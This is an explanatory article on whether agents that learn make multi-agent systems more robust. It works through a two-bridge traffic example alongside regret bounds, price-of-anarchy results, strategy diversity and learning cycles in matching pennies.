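# Does learning make multi-agent systems more robust?

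## What it means to add learning, and what counts as robust

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, or agents, that choose their actions separately and share the consequences. Agents can be drivers on a road network, trading programs in a market, robots in a warehouse, or language-model programs that split a computing task between them. Each agent has a policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. Some agents keep the same policy for as long as the system runs, while others learn, which means that their policies change with experience.

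Game theorists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have all studied whether learning helps a multi-agent system cope when something goes wrong. Their answers conflict, partly because they use "learning" and "robust" to mean several different things. The question has some practical urgency. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents that adapt while in use to spread, because they will have a competitive advantage over agents that do not. They also list feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another among the main risks.

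### Two bridges, one of them damaged

The Carola Bridge in Dresden, which carried 30,000 to 32,000 vehicles a day across the Elbe, collapsed early on 11 September 2024. *How did the Urban Network Flow Adapt to the Collapse* (Ijaradar, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared traffic counts from the three weeks before and the three weeks after. About 14,000 vehicles a day moved to the Albert Bridge and 6,000 to the Marien Bridge. Two other bridges took smaller numbers, and about 8,000 vehicles no longer appeared at any monitored crossing. The Marien Bridge had already been close to full, and peak periods on the bridge and its approach roads grew by up to 250 minutes.

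Dresden's drivers clearly changed their behavior, but it is much harder to tell whether being able to do so helped the city cope better. A simplified version of the problem shows why.

Suppose 1,200 drivers cross a river every morning, by a north bridge or a south bridge. Crossing either bridge takes one minute for every twenty drivers who choose it. With 600 on each, everybody needs 30 minutes. Then damage halves the capacity of the south bridge, so crossing it takes one minute for every ten drivers. If nobody changes route, the north bridge still takes 30 minutes, the south bridge takes 60, and the average is 45. These drivers are fixed agents, meaning their policies do not change during the period of interest.

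Drivers who learn will notice the difference, and some will move north. Moving saves time until 800 drivers use the north bridge and 400 use the south, when both crossings take 40 minutes. That split is an equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

Whether the drivers reach the equilibrium depends on how strongly they react to each morning's experience. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, use a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights update. If $x_n$ is the share of drivers on the first route on day $n$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are that day's costs on the two routes, the ratio of first-route to second-route drivers on the next day is

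$$\frac{x_{n+1}}{1-x_{n+1}} = \frac{x_n}{1-x_n}\,(1-\epsilon)^{c_1-c_2}$$

A slow route loses weight, and the learning rate, or step size, $\epsilon$ sets how much. It is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far an agent changes its policy in response to one round of experience. After the first morning of damage, a rate of 0.01 puts about 690 drivers on the north bridge the next day, while a rate of 0.05 puts about 990 there, well above the equilibrium number.

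Regret measures how much worse an agent did than it would have done by always taking the best single action. A driver who takes the damaged south bridge for fifty mornings while 600 others use the north bridge spends 60 minutes each time instead of 30, for a total regret of 1,500 minutes. At the equilibrium, regret is zero. Learning is called no-regret if its average regret per round falls towards zero. Real commuters seem to have some regret. *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), a field study of students' journeys in Singapore, found a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds on a variant of this measure, for trips that averaged about 29 minutes.

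Regret is measured for each agent separately, though, and what helps one agent may not help the system. One south-side driver who switches to the north bridge saves half an hour. If all 600 switch on the same morning, the north crossing takes 60 minutes. The drivers who switched save no time and those already using the north bridge lose half an hour, so the average crossing takes longer than if nobody had learned.

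### Where the learning happens

In much of the work on multi-agent learning, training ends before the system goes into use. Designers run the agents through many simulated episodes, adjust their policies to earn more reward (reinforcement learning), and then freeze those policies. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for small drones, robot hands, traffic and power grids this way, then held every policy fixed while they introduced disturbances.

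An agent of this kind counts as fixed during deployment even though its actions may change. A driver whose rule is "use whichever bridge the radio reports as faster" may switch bridges every day without changing the rule. A fixed agent can therefore respond to a disturbance, and with a good rule it may respond sooner than a learner who has to find out which bridge is slow by driving across it.

The drivers who follow multiplicative weights update, by contrast, keep revising their policies while the system runs. For agents built on a large language model, the closest equivalent is to keep changing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. But Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, point out that retraining after every session costs too much, and that fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions tends to weaken a model's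 general abilities.

A language-model agent can also adapt with its weights untouched, through notes, memory or instructions that it carries from one task to the next. Surveys of the field, such as *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), treat weight updates and external memory as separate families of methods, and *ENGRAM* (2026) draws the same line. Chen and colleagues write the policy as $\pi_{\theta,c}$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the "harness", meaning everything wrapped around the model: system prompt, stored memories, skill files and control code. The weights stay constant while the harness changes by

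$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t, \mathcal{H}_t)$$

where $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the experience collected so far and $f$ is the update procedure. Since the policy depends on both parts, it changes whenever $c$ changes. An experimenter who freezes the weights and leaves the memory running still has a learning agent.

A growing log is not enough to count as learning. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) requires that a stored record help shape later behaviour, and *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) excludes agents that only append to logs or compress their context under fixed rules. The boundary is a little blurred for a model that rereads a longer and longer conversation and acts differently as a result. Experimenters can treat the conversation as something a fixed policy observes or as part of a changing policy. Either convention is acceptable if they state it and build the non-learning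 version of the agent to match.

### Four properties that share a name

The term "robustness" is also used inconsistently. Woods (2015), reviewing the engineering literature, sorted uses of the word "resilience" into four concepts, one of which was a synonym for robustness. Li and colleagues criticise the same confusion in multi-agent reinforcement learning and distinguish the two words using the example of a city's power grid. On an ordinary day, the grid faces sensor noise, voltage fluctuations and shifts in local demand, and robustness means operating steadily despite them. After an earthquake or a major short circuit, which may black out whole districts, robustness is the amount of service that survives, and resilience is the grid's capacity to stabilise and resume normal operation.

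Their formal version of robustness is the reward that a policy collects while the disturbance is present:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_0}\big[\,G_0 \mid \pi,\ u\ \text{present}\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint policy of all the agents, $u$ is one disturbance out of a given set, $s_0$ is a starting state of the usual kind, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over these and over chance events during the run. $G_0$ is the total reward from step 0 onwards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. Resilience is the reward that the policy collects once the disturbance has stopped:

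$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\big[\,G_{t_u} \mid \pi,\ u\ \text{absent}\,\big]$$

The run now starts at time $t_u$, in the state $s_u$ where the disturbance left the system. $G_{t_u}$ is the sum of discounted rewards from that step on, and the agents face no further disturbance.

Both formulas assume a fixed $\pi$. When agents learn during deployment, the disturbance leaves behind a changed policy as well as a changed state. In the two-bridge example, suppose the learners have settled at 800 on the north bridge and 400 on the south when engineers restore the south bridge to full capacity. On the first morning after the repair, the north crossing takes 40 minutes and the south crossing takes 20.

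| Average crossing time in minutes | Before the damage | During the damage | First morning after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed drivers | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Learners, once settled | 30 | 40 | 33⅓ |

The fixed drivers recover at once, because they never adjusted to the damage in the first place. The learners have to unlearn it. In this example learning improves robustness and, for a while, makes resilience worse. (The learners' first morning of damage also costs 45 minutes, since they have had nothing to learn from yet.)

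Recovery can reasonably be scored in other ways. A sum of rewards combines how fast a system recovers with how well it performs afterwards. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead sets a maximum time for agents to return to their best actions and a minimum time for which they must then keep to them. A sum also favours any policy that earns more in all conditions, even one that loses a larger share of its performance when disrupted. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) avoids this by comparing only systems that performed equally well before the disruption. Where that is impossible, reporting both the level of performance and the drop from the system's own baseline seems sensible.

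Theorists of learning in games usually study properties other than these two. Some study dynamic stability, which is whether agents' behaviour settles and returns to the same point after a small push. Others study total cost through the price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a central planner could reach. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) calls a bound on this ratio "robust" if it still holds when agents have not reached an equilibrium, for instance for the average cost of no-regret learners. This definition does not involve the failure of any part of the system, such as a bridge.

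A system can have any one of these properties and lack another. In the two-route model of Chotibut and colleagues, the price of anarchy is exactly 1, so the equilibrium is as good as any arrangement a planner could choose. Yet when demand is high enough for a given learning rate, the drivers never settle into that equilibrium. If the routes are evenly matched, almost all the drivers can end up switching together from one route to the other, with an average travel time close to twice the minimum. On the undamaged bridges, that would put 1,200 drivers on one bridge and make the trip take 60 minutes instead of 30.

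Behaviour can also be stable but inefficient. Suppose a bypass takes 60 minutes however many drivers use it, and a direct road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. The direct road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. No driver can save time by switching, but the average trip is a third longer than it needs to be, because a planner could cut it to 45 minutes by sending half the traffic round the bypass.

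Two of Li and colleagues' drone tests show the difference between robustness and resilience. In one, a pair of drones still reached its common goal despite extra and larger obstacles. But when the pair started from where that disturbance had left it, close to the goal, one drone accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to hold their positions. In the other test, a pair drifted off target while its sensors gave false readings, then flew accurately to its goals once the readings were clean.

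None of these properties requires learning. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) gives the example of a phone network that may keep its users connected after a base station fails simply because it has redundant links. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a review of multi-robot systems, lists anticipation and system-wide reorganisation as sources of resilience, along with real-time adaptation.

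### The comparison that settles the question

Testing whether learning makes a system more robust requires running the same system through the same disturbance twice, once with agents that learn and once with agents that do not. Both runs should start from the same policies and give the agents the same information. They should also continue after the disturbance ends, to capture any performance lost while agents unlearn what they learned during it. Wei and colleagues call the process of updating "self-evolution" and reserve "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established.

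Chen and colleagues' experiment on single agents comes close to this design. They measured each agent against the same agent with its original harness. In one test the agents first met requests with missing details, where the right move was to ask the user, and then requests with every detail supplied, where needless questions cost them marks. A method that rewrites part of the system prompt raised accuracy on the first kind of request by 15.5 percentage points. By the end of the second phase only 2.5 points of that gain remained. Next to its own peak the agent had got much worse, and next to an agent that had never learned it was still slightly ahead. (Chen and colleagues call the retention of old skills "stability", which is yet another use of that word.)

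Whether learning appears to make a system more robust can depend on which fixed agent it is compared with. Freezing the learners' policies when the disturbance begins isolates what further updating contributes, but a designer choosing between learning and a good fixed rule needs a stronger baseline. Suppose the city had told 200 named south-side drivers in advance to go north whenever the south bridge is damaged. They and everyone else would cross in 40 minutes on the first morning of damage and in 30 on the first morning after the repair. Both times are faster than the learners', but the rule exists only because somebody foresaw the damage, so the case for learning is strongest for disturbances that nobody planned for.

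Two other comparisons are common in the literature, but neither shows whether learning agents are more robust than fixed ones. The price of anarchy uses a central planner as its benchmark, so it doesn't show how fixed agents would perform. Roughgarden's general bound for road networks in which delay grows linearly with traffic is 5/2. On the undamaged bridges, this guarantees that learners average no more than 75 minutes, while fixed drivers take 30. On the damaged bridges, settled learners match the planner exactly, and fixed drivers do worse than both. Comparisons between learning methods also leave out fixed agents. Li and colleagues can show which training choices produce sturdier policies, but every policy they ranked was trained, so the ranking cannot show whether a hand-written controller would have held up better.

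Field data seldom include the second run, in which agents do not learn. Ijaradar and colleagues could compare Dresden before and after the bridge collapse, but they could not observe a Dresden where drivers kept to their old habits afterward. It is also unclear what keeping those habits would have meant for drivers who used the bridge. The analyst has to give a fixed agent some rule for what to do after the collapse, and the measured benefit of learning depends on that rule.

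## The case that learning absorbs change

The usual argument for building learning into a multi-agent system is that its designer cannot know everything the agents will face. In their 1999 book chapter *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sen and Weiss point out that such systems tend to operate in large, open and unpredictable environments. To specify the right behaviour in advance, a designer would have to know which conditions will arise, which agents will be present then, and how those agents should react to the conditions and to one another. Since this is extremely difficult and sometimes impossible, they conclude that the only feasible course is to let the agents improve while the system runs.

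The argument has three premises: designers cannot foresee every condition, fixed rules fail outside the conditions they were written for, and learners notice the failure and adjust. If all three are true, a system of learners should lose less performance than a system of fixed agents when something unexpected happens. However, some of the premises are less certain than others, and together they are not enough to establish the conclusion.

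### Testing the premises

The first premise is hard to deny, especially for open systems. Sen and Weiss stress that agents in such systems must deal with other agents whose goals, abilities and lifespans vary. Even a designer who listed every possible flood and bridge failure would not know which other agents will be on the road.

The second premise is weaker, because a rule can cover conditions its author never thought of. The driver who takes whichever bridge the radio reports as faster will cope with a flood, a marathon or a barge strike. The rule's author only had to foresee that crossing times would vary and that the radio would report them. The rule fails if the radio stops working, or if a third bridge opens and the radio doesn't report on it. But learners have similar limits, because somebody chose the actions they compare and the signal they learn from. A driver who learns by comparing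 two bridges will not discover a ferry that way.

Sen and Weiss themselves describe the main difficulty with the third premise and call it the credit-assignment problem. When performance changes, a learner has to work out which actions caused the change. In a multi-agent system, this means dividing the credit or blame among the actions of different agents, then tracing each agent's action back to the knowledge and decisions behind it.

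The two-bridge example shows how the first part can go wrong. When all 600 south-side drivers move north at once, the drivers already there see only that their crossing time has doubled. They cannot tell whether the north bridge has lost half its capacity or twice as many people are using it. Agents that share a single team reward are even worse off, because one agent's mistake lowers the reward that all the others learn from.

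Sen and Weiss's third premise also depends on how they define learning. They count acquiring knowledge or skill as learning only if it improves the system's performance. This makes the premise nearly true by definition, but it also means that nobody can say a system learns until its performance has improved. If learning instead means any change in policy caused by experience, agents can learn and perform worse.

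Even if every agent adjusts sensibly, the system may not benefit. Sen and Weiss write of agents improving "their own and the overall system performance", as though the two went together, but the example of the 600 drivers who all switch at once shows that they don't always. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that individual adjustments produce a better result for everyone. Two lines of research provide one. The first describes a mechanism, and the second proves a limit on total cost.

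### Hogg and Huberman's reward mechanism

In the late 1980s Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg began to model large collections of programs that compete for computing resources. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) summarises their finding that when agents choose resources using old information about other agents' choices, the system may settle, oscillate or become chaotic. As a remedy, Hogg and Huberman's *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991) proposed rewarding agents according to how well their strategies performed.

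Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the equations and a worked run. There are two resources. If a fraction $f$ of the agents use the first, each of them earns $4 + 7f - 5.333f^2$, and each user of the second earns $7 - 3(1-f)$. The two payoffs are equal when three quarters of the agents use the first resource, and no other split has a higher average payoff. Agents reconsider their choice at random moments, at an average rate $\alpha$. They perceive the payoffs with some error and pick the resource that looks better. If $\rho$ is the probability of picking the first one, then

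$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\alpha\big(f(t) - \rho(f(t-\tau))\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the age of the agents' information. With fresh information, the system settles with about 70 per cent of the agents on the first resource. The errors in perception keep it from reaching 75 per cent, but they cost less than one per cent of the average payoff.

When information is delayed, agents keep crowding onto a resource after it has stopped being attractive, then leave together. With these payoffs and error levels, the resting point becomes unstable once the information is older than about 0.6 of the average time between an agent's decisions. In Youssefmir and Huberman's run, 99 per cent of the agents start with information five such intervals old, and the system is chaotic at first.

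The reward mechanism gives each agent a second choice to make. Besides a resource, it picks a strategy, which in this run is the age of the information it will use. There are 100 strategies, with delays spread evenly from 5 to 45. The share $f_s$ of agents who follow strategy $s$ changes by

$$\frac{df_s}{dt} = -\gamma\,(f_s - \eta_s)$$

where $\eta_s$ is the fraction of the whole system's payoff that goes to users of strategy $s$, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which agents reconsider their strategies. A strategy with 1 per cent of the agents and 1.2 per cent of the payoff gains followers. As the mix of strategies spreads out, the oscillations die away and the system settles. Later shocks die away too.

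Older information can help both the driver who uses it and traffic as a whole. Suppose that all 1,200 drivers in the two-bridge example go where traffic was light yesterday. If everyone was on the north bridge yesterday, everyone goes south today and north again tomorrow. A driver who instead uses the counts from two days ago always takes the bridge the others have just left, and crosses almost alone. Because this works so well, other drivers start doing it too. Once half the drivers use two-day-old counts, the two groups take opposite bridges, each bridge carries 600, and the older information no longer gives an advantage.

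A reward for success can turn a nearly uniform population into a diverse one. Diversity stabilizes the system because agents with different delays react to the same swing at different times, so their reactions partly cancel. Hogg and Huberman also worked out the minimum diversity that stability requires.

The equation tracks only how many agents follow each strategy, so it fits both learning by individuals and selection in a population. Youssefmir and Huberman have in mind agents that learn, changing their own policies by copying successful neighbours or keeping records of how well each strategy has done. But an operator could get the same result by deleting programs that earn little and running more copies of those that earn a lot. The system would then adapt without any program changing its policy. In either case the mix of strategies improves. Once the system has settled, every delay earns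 the same, so no agent has a better strategy than any other.

When all strategies earn the same, nothing holds the mix of strategies in place, and it drifts at random. In simulations with 5,000 agents, Youssefmir and Huberman found that the drift sometimes carried the mix out of the stable region. A burst of instability followed, until the reward mechanism pushed the mix back. In a smaller version with 2,000 agents and three strategies, faster switching made the bursts shorter but more frequent. They still prefer that agents keep switching, because a frozen mix might not stay stable if the payoffs changed drastically. This is the argument from unforeseen conditions again, and they raise it as a possibility they did not test.

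Agents can also be diverse without learning. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports that for groups acting on delayed information, adding diversity or uncertainty can restore stability however long the delay. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* examines two ways for a designer to build in diversity. Giving agents different preferences moves the system's resting point and guarantees some loss of performance. Giving them different switching costs does not move the resting point, and under certain conditions payoffs stay close to the best possible. So a population of fixed but varied agents might have done as well as Hogg and Huberman's adapting one. The advantage of the reward mechanism is that nobody has to choose the variety in advance.

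### A limit on total cost

The second line of research covers any learning method that keeps regret low. It relies on a property of games that Roughgarden calls smoothness.

Let $s$ be the combination of actions that the agents are taking, $C_i(s)$ the cost to agent $i$, and $C(s)$ the total. Let $s^*$ be the combination that a central planner would choose. Now imagine that agent $i$ alone switches to its part of the planner's arrangement, $s_i^*$, while all the others carry on as before. Its cost would be $C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i})$. Repeat the exercise for each agent separately and add up the results. The game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, with $\mu$ less than 1, if this sum always satisfies

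$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s)$$

for every pair of combinations $s$ and $s^*$. Loosely, the condition limits how much the other agents' behaviour can spoil a good action for the agent who takes it.

Regret comes in when the agents play for $T$ rounds. Agent $i$'s regret $R_i$ compares its total cost with that of the best single action, so its cost cannot exceed the cost of always playing $s_i^*$ by more than $R_i$:

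$$\sum_{t} C_i(s^t) \le \sum_{t} C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^t) + R_i$$

Here $s^t$ is what the agents did in round $t$. Adding up this inequality over all the agents, and applying the smoothness condition in each round, gives

$$\sum_t C(s^t) \le \lambda\, T\, C(s^*) + \mu \sum_t C(s^t) + \sum_i R_i$$

The agents' actual cost now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left and dividing by $(1-\mu)T$ leaves

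$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t C(s^t) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*) + \frac{1}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}$$

For no-regret learners the last term shrinks towards zero, so their average cost ends up at no more than $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the planner's. The agents don't need to know what the planner would have told them to do, because an agent with low regret against its best action also has low regret against all the others, including $s_i^*$.

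To get a number, one needs $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for a particular kind of game. In a congestion game with affine costs, each agent uses one or more resources, such as roads, and a road with $x$ users costs each of them $ax + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are not negative. Suppose that $z$ agents now use a certain road and the planner would put $y$ there. If one of those $y$ agents switched to the road on its own, it would find at most $z + 1$ users, itself included. All $y$ of these imagined switches together therefore cost at most $y(a(z+1) + b)$. Roughgarden's proof then relies on a fact about whole numbers:

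$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^2$$

(The two sides are equal when $y = 1$ and $z$ is 1 or 2, so there is no slack to remove.) Multiplying by $a$, adding the $b$ terms and summing over all the roads gives the smoothness condition with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$. The limit is then

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu} = \frac{5/3}{2/3} = \frac{5}{2}$$

Some affine games have equilibria with 5/2 times the minimum total travel time, so the limit of 5/2 can't be lowered for affine games in general. The limit is lower when there are so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic. *Learning in Games* (Foster, Li and colleagues, 2016) quotes $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/4$ for that case, which gives 4/3. The earlier example of the direct road and the bypass reaches this limit exactly, with 60 minutes at equilibrium and 45 under the planner.

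The value of the 5/2 guarantee is clearer when the damage is severe. If the south bridge keeps only a tenth of its capacity, the 600 drivers who stay there take 300 minutes to cross, and the average over both bridges is 165. A planner could get everyone across in about 55 minutes, so drivers with low regret average at most about 136. As the damage gets worse, the average for drivers who never move rises without limit. But a planner can always send all 1,200 drivers over the north bridge, which takes 60 minutes, so low-regret drivers can never average more than 150. This is probably the best formal support for the idea that learning absorbs change, because low-regret drivers' average crossing time stays within a fixed multiple of the best still achievable, whatever happens to the south bridge.

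The limit on the average holds even if behaviour never settles down, since Roughgarden notes that low regret is compatible with strong oscillation over long periods. It doesn't rule out individual rounds that are far worse than the average. The derivation also treats every round as a fresh start, which is wrong for queues, where unfinished work carries over.

### When the agents keep changing

The result so far assumes that the same agents play the same game throughout. In real systems agents come and go, and a guarantee for a stable population is little evidence that learning copes with change. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends the result to systems with turnover.

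In this model, each player leaves after each round with probability $p$, independently of the others, so a player stays for $1/p$ rounds on average. A newcomer replaces each player who leaves, and an adversary may choose the newcomers. In a road network, for example, a newcomer may have a different start and destination from the driver who left. Nobody announces the changes, so the remaining players discover them only through their own costs.

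Ordinary regret is too weak a standard here. If one route takes 20 minutes for fifty mornings and 60 minutes for the next fifty, and a second route does the reverse, each averages 40 minutes over the hundred mornings. A driver who always takes the first route therefore has no regret over the whole period, despite wasting 40 minutes a day for the last fifty mornings. We can detect this failure only by measuring regret over the second half separately.

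Lykouris and colleagues therefore require low *adaptive* regret, which means low regret over every interval of rounds. For an interval that starts at $\tau_1$ and ends just before $\tau_2$, it is

$$R(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=\tau_1}^{\tau_2-1} \big(L(s^t,t) - L(a,t)\big)$$

where $L(s^t,t)$ is the agent's loss in round $t$ and $L(a,t)$ is what action $a$ would have cost it. No algorithm can do well on very short intervals, because an agent needs time to find out what has changed. But there are algorithms whose expected regret on any interval is at most

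$$C_R\sqrt{(\tau_2-\tau_1)\ln(N\tau_2)}$$

with $N$ the number of available actions and $C_R$ a constant below 2. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the interval's length, so the average per round falls. Most of these algorithms work by giving less weight to the distant past.

The proof follows the earlier one, except that the planner's arrangement now changes over time. Suppose agent $i$'s part in it changes $K_i$ times in $T$ rounds. These changes divide the rounds into $K_i + 1$ intervals, and within each interval the agent's regret is measured against a single action. The total regret over all intervals is at most $C_R\sqrt{(K_i+1)\,T\ln(NT)}$. If the changes are rare enough, the regret per round is still small, and the smoothness argument works as before.

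The same reasoning applies to a disturbance such as a damaged bridge. The damage and the later repair split every driver's record into three intervals. If all three are long, the drivers' average travel time is at most about 5/2 times what a planner could have achieved by rerouting traffic after each change.

Turnover is harder to handle because one newcomer can change the best arrangement for everybody, and with many players somebody is new in almost every round. Lykouris and colleagues solve this by comparing the players' results with those of an arrangement that is slightly worse than the best but much more stable. For congestion games, they find such an arrangement with methods from differential privacy, which studies computations whose results reveal little about any one person's data. If one person's data barely affect the arrangement for the others, replacing that person barely changes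 it for them.

For affine congestion games the result is that the players' expected total cost is at most $\tfrac{5}{2}(1+\eta)$ times the planner's, for any chosen margin $\eta > 0$, as long as

$$p \le \frac{C\,\eta^4}{m^{10}\,\ln T}$$

Here $m$ is the number of roads. For $n$ players, the factor $C$ is

$$C = \left(\frac{5}{1692}\right)^2 \frac{r^4}{C_R^2\,\log^2(mn)\,\ln n}$$

where $r$ is the smallest value of $a$ on any road divided by the largest value of $a + b$. What matters most to Lykouris and colleagues is that $n$ appears only inside logarithms. If players simply restarted their learning after each announced change, the permitted $p$ would shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so that only a handful of players could change at a time however large the system. Here the permitted share of newcomers falls very slowly as the system grows, which is why they can say that nearly a constant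 fraction of a large population may turn over in every round.

The amount of turnover the theorem permits is much less impressive. For the two undamaged bridges with 1,200 drivers, a margin of 10 per cent, $C_R = 2$, natural logarithms and the shortest run the theorem allows ($1/p$ rounds), the permitted $p$ is about $10^{-17}$ per morning. At that rate, the city would get a new driver less than once every hundred billion years. Learners may still cope with faster turnover, because the condition is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, and the proof uses loose constants. The theorem therefore shows how tolerance for turnover scales with the size of a system, but gives almost no indication of how much turnover a particular city or market can stand.

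Foster and colleagues later proved a similar guarantee that permits faster turnover and works with simpler algorithms, including a variant of multiplicative weights update that mixes a little uniform randomness into every round. Under the plain version, a route that has been slow for a long time loses nearly all its weight and takes a long time to regain it. The added randomness keeps some weight on every route, so an agent can return to a neglected route more quickly when conditions change.

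### The missing comparison with fixed agents

All of these theorems compare learners with a planner, not with fixed agents. Roughgarden's guarantee holds for any agents with low regret, whether or not they learn, so it also covers fixed drivers who split evenly between two undamaged bridges. When the south bridge loses half its capacity, drivers who never adjust have regret, but their average trip is still far shorter than the 100 minutes that the 5/2 limit would allow for learners.

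The agents' information also matters. Players in the turnover theorems learn after each round how well every alternative would have worked. A driver would know yesterday's crossing time on both bridges, and a fixed agent with the same knowledge could follow a rule that uses it. The theorems also cover only long-run averages, so they don't show how bad the first mornings after a disturbance may be or how quickly the system recovers.

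*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) simulates agents that learn and agents that do not. In the simulation, 240 agents on a network choose between conforming and breaking the rules, and an institution punishes rule-breakers based on an alarm signal that may be out of date. Some agents ignore the alarm. Others have no memory and react to its current level with a simple threshold rule. A third kind uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Itkin counts a run as a "runaway" if the share of rule-breakers swings widely enough to pass a set threshold.

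| Agents | No delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | No runaways | No runaways at any delay |
| React by a threshold rule | All runs stable | 96% runaways by a delay of 8 steps |
| Q-learning | About 42% of runs stable | 66% runaways at a delay of 20 steps |

Itkin concludes that learning partly protects the system, because learners remember past punishment and are slower to exploit a lull in enforcement. The learners were steadier than the threshold agents, which follow a fixed rule, when the alarm was delayed, but less steady when there was no delay. The agents that ignored the alarm were steady throughout, since a late signal could not mislead them. Itkin's runs also contain no outside shock, so they test dynamic stability and not the ability to cope with unforeseen conditions, where the case for learning should be strongest.

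## The case that learning creates cycles and chaos

Itkin's Q-learning agents often became unstable even when the alarm was up to date. Game theorists have known since the 1960s that learning alone can make a system unstable, because each learning agent is part of what the others are learning about.

*The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) sets out the argument with two agents, A and B. A's behaviour depends on what A has learned about B. B can observe that behaviour and may change its own in response, which makes what A learned out of date. B has the same problem when learning about A. A method that works for one learner in a fixed setting may therefore fail when several learners use it on one another.

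Machine-learning researchers call this problem non-stationarity. The usual convergence proofs for a single learner assume that an action that worked yesterday will work equally well today, which is no longer true once other agents are learning too. *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) describes abrupt performance shifts and oscillations as routine in multi-agent training, even between runs with the same architecture and settings.

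*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) explains geometrically how learning with two agents differs from learning alone. A single agent that keeps reducing its cost moves downhill on one surface, so it can never return to an earlier point. Two agents have two surfaces, and each agent's steps change the slope under the other. Their combined movement need not be downhill on any surface, so it can cycle. It can also stop at a point where one agent could still do better by moving, or it can avoid an equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues found many examples of learning that avoids an equilibrium in linear-quadratic games, a standard test bed for multi-agent reinforcement learning.

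### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which this happens. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match, and loses one if they differ. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

Let $a$ be the first player's probability of heads minus one half, and $b$ the same for the second player. The first player's expected winnings are $4ab$ and the second's are $-4ab$. Suppose that after each round both players take a gradient step, which means that each shifts its own probability in the direction that raises its own winnings, in proportion to the slope. The slope is $4b$ for the first player and $-4a$ for the second. With a learning rate of 0.025, the combined step is 0.1:

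$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.1\,b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - 0.1\,a_t$$

Squaring and adding gives the squared distance from equilibrium. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$a_{t+1}^2 + b_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(a_t^2 + b_t^2)$$

The squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1 per cent a round, wherever the players start. After 100 rounds they are about 1.64 times as far from equilibrium as when they began. If the first player starts by playing heads 60 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, they spiral outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds. After about 330 rounds, one of them shows the same side every time.

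Neither player makes an obvious mistake. When the second player shows too many heads, the first should show more heads too. But the second then moves towards tails, and the first is soon responding to a bias that has disappeared.

Two fixed players would never change their strategies, but this stability is not worth much. A player who always shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of a fifth of a penny a round to an opponent who always shows tails, and never adjusts to stop the loss.

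Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it. In the limit of continuous time, the equations become $da/dt = b$ and $db/dt = -a$ (with time rescaled), and the players move in a circle. A small push moves them onto a different circle, where they stay. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a much wider class of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, behaves the same way. Under a standard model of learning, the players' policies move like linked oscillators.

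### Why play keeps returning

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this kind of circling occurs across a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Under these rules, an agent keeps a running score of what each action would have earned so far. It then picks the policy that maximises its expected score minus a penalty, which usually discourages it from relying too much on a few actions. One choice of penalty gives the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights update, and the two players may use different penalties.

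Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, an equilibrium where every action has some chance of being played. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies return infinitely often to within any chosen distance of where they began, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

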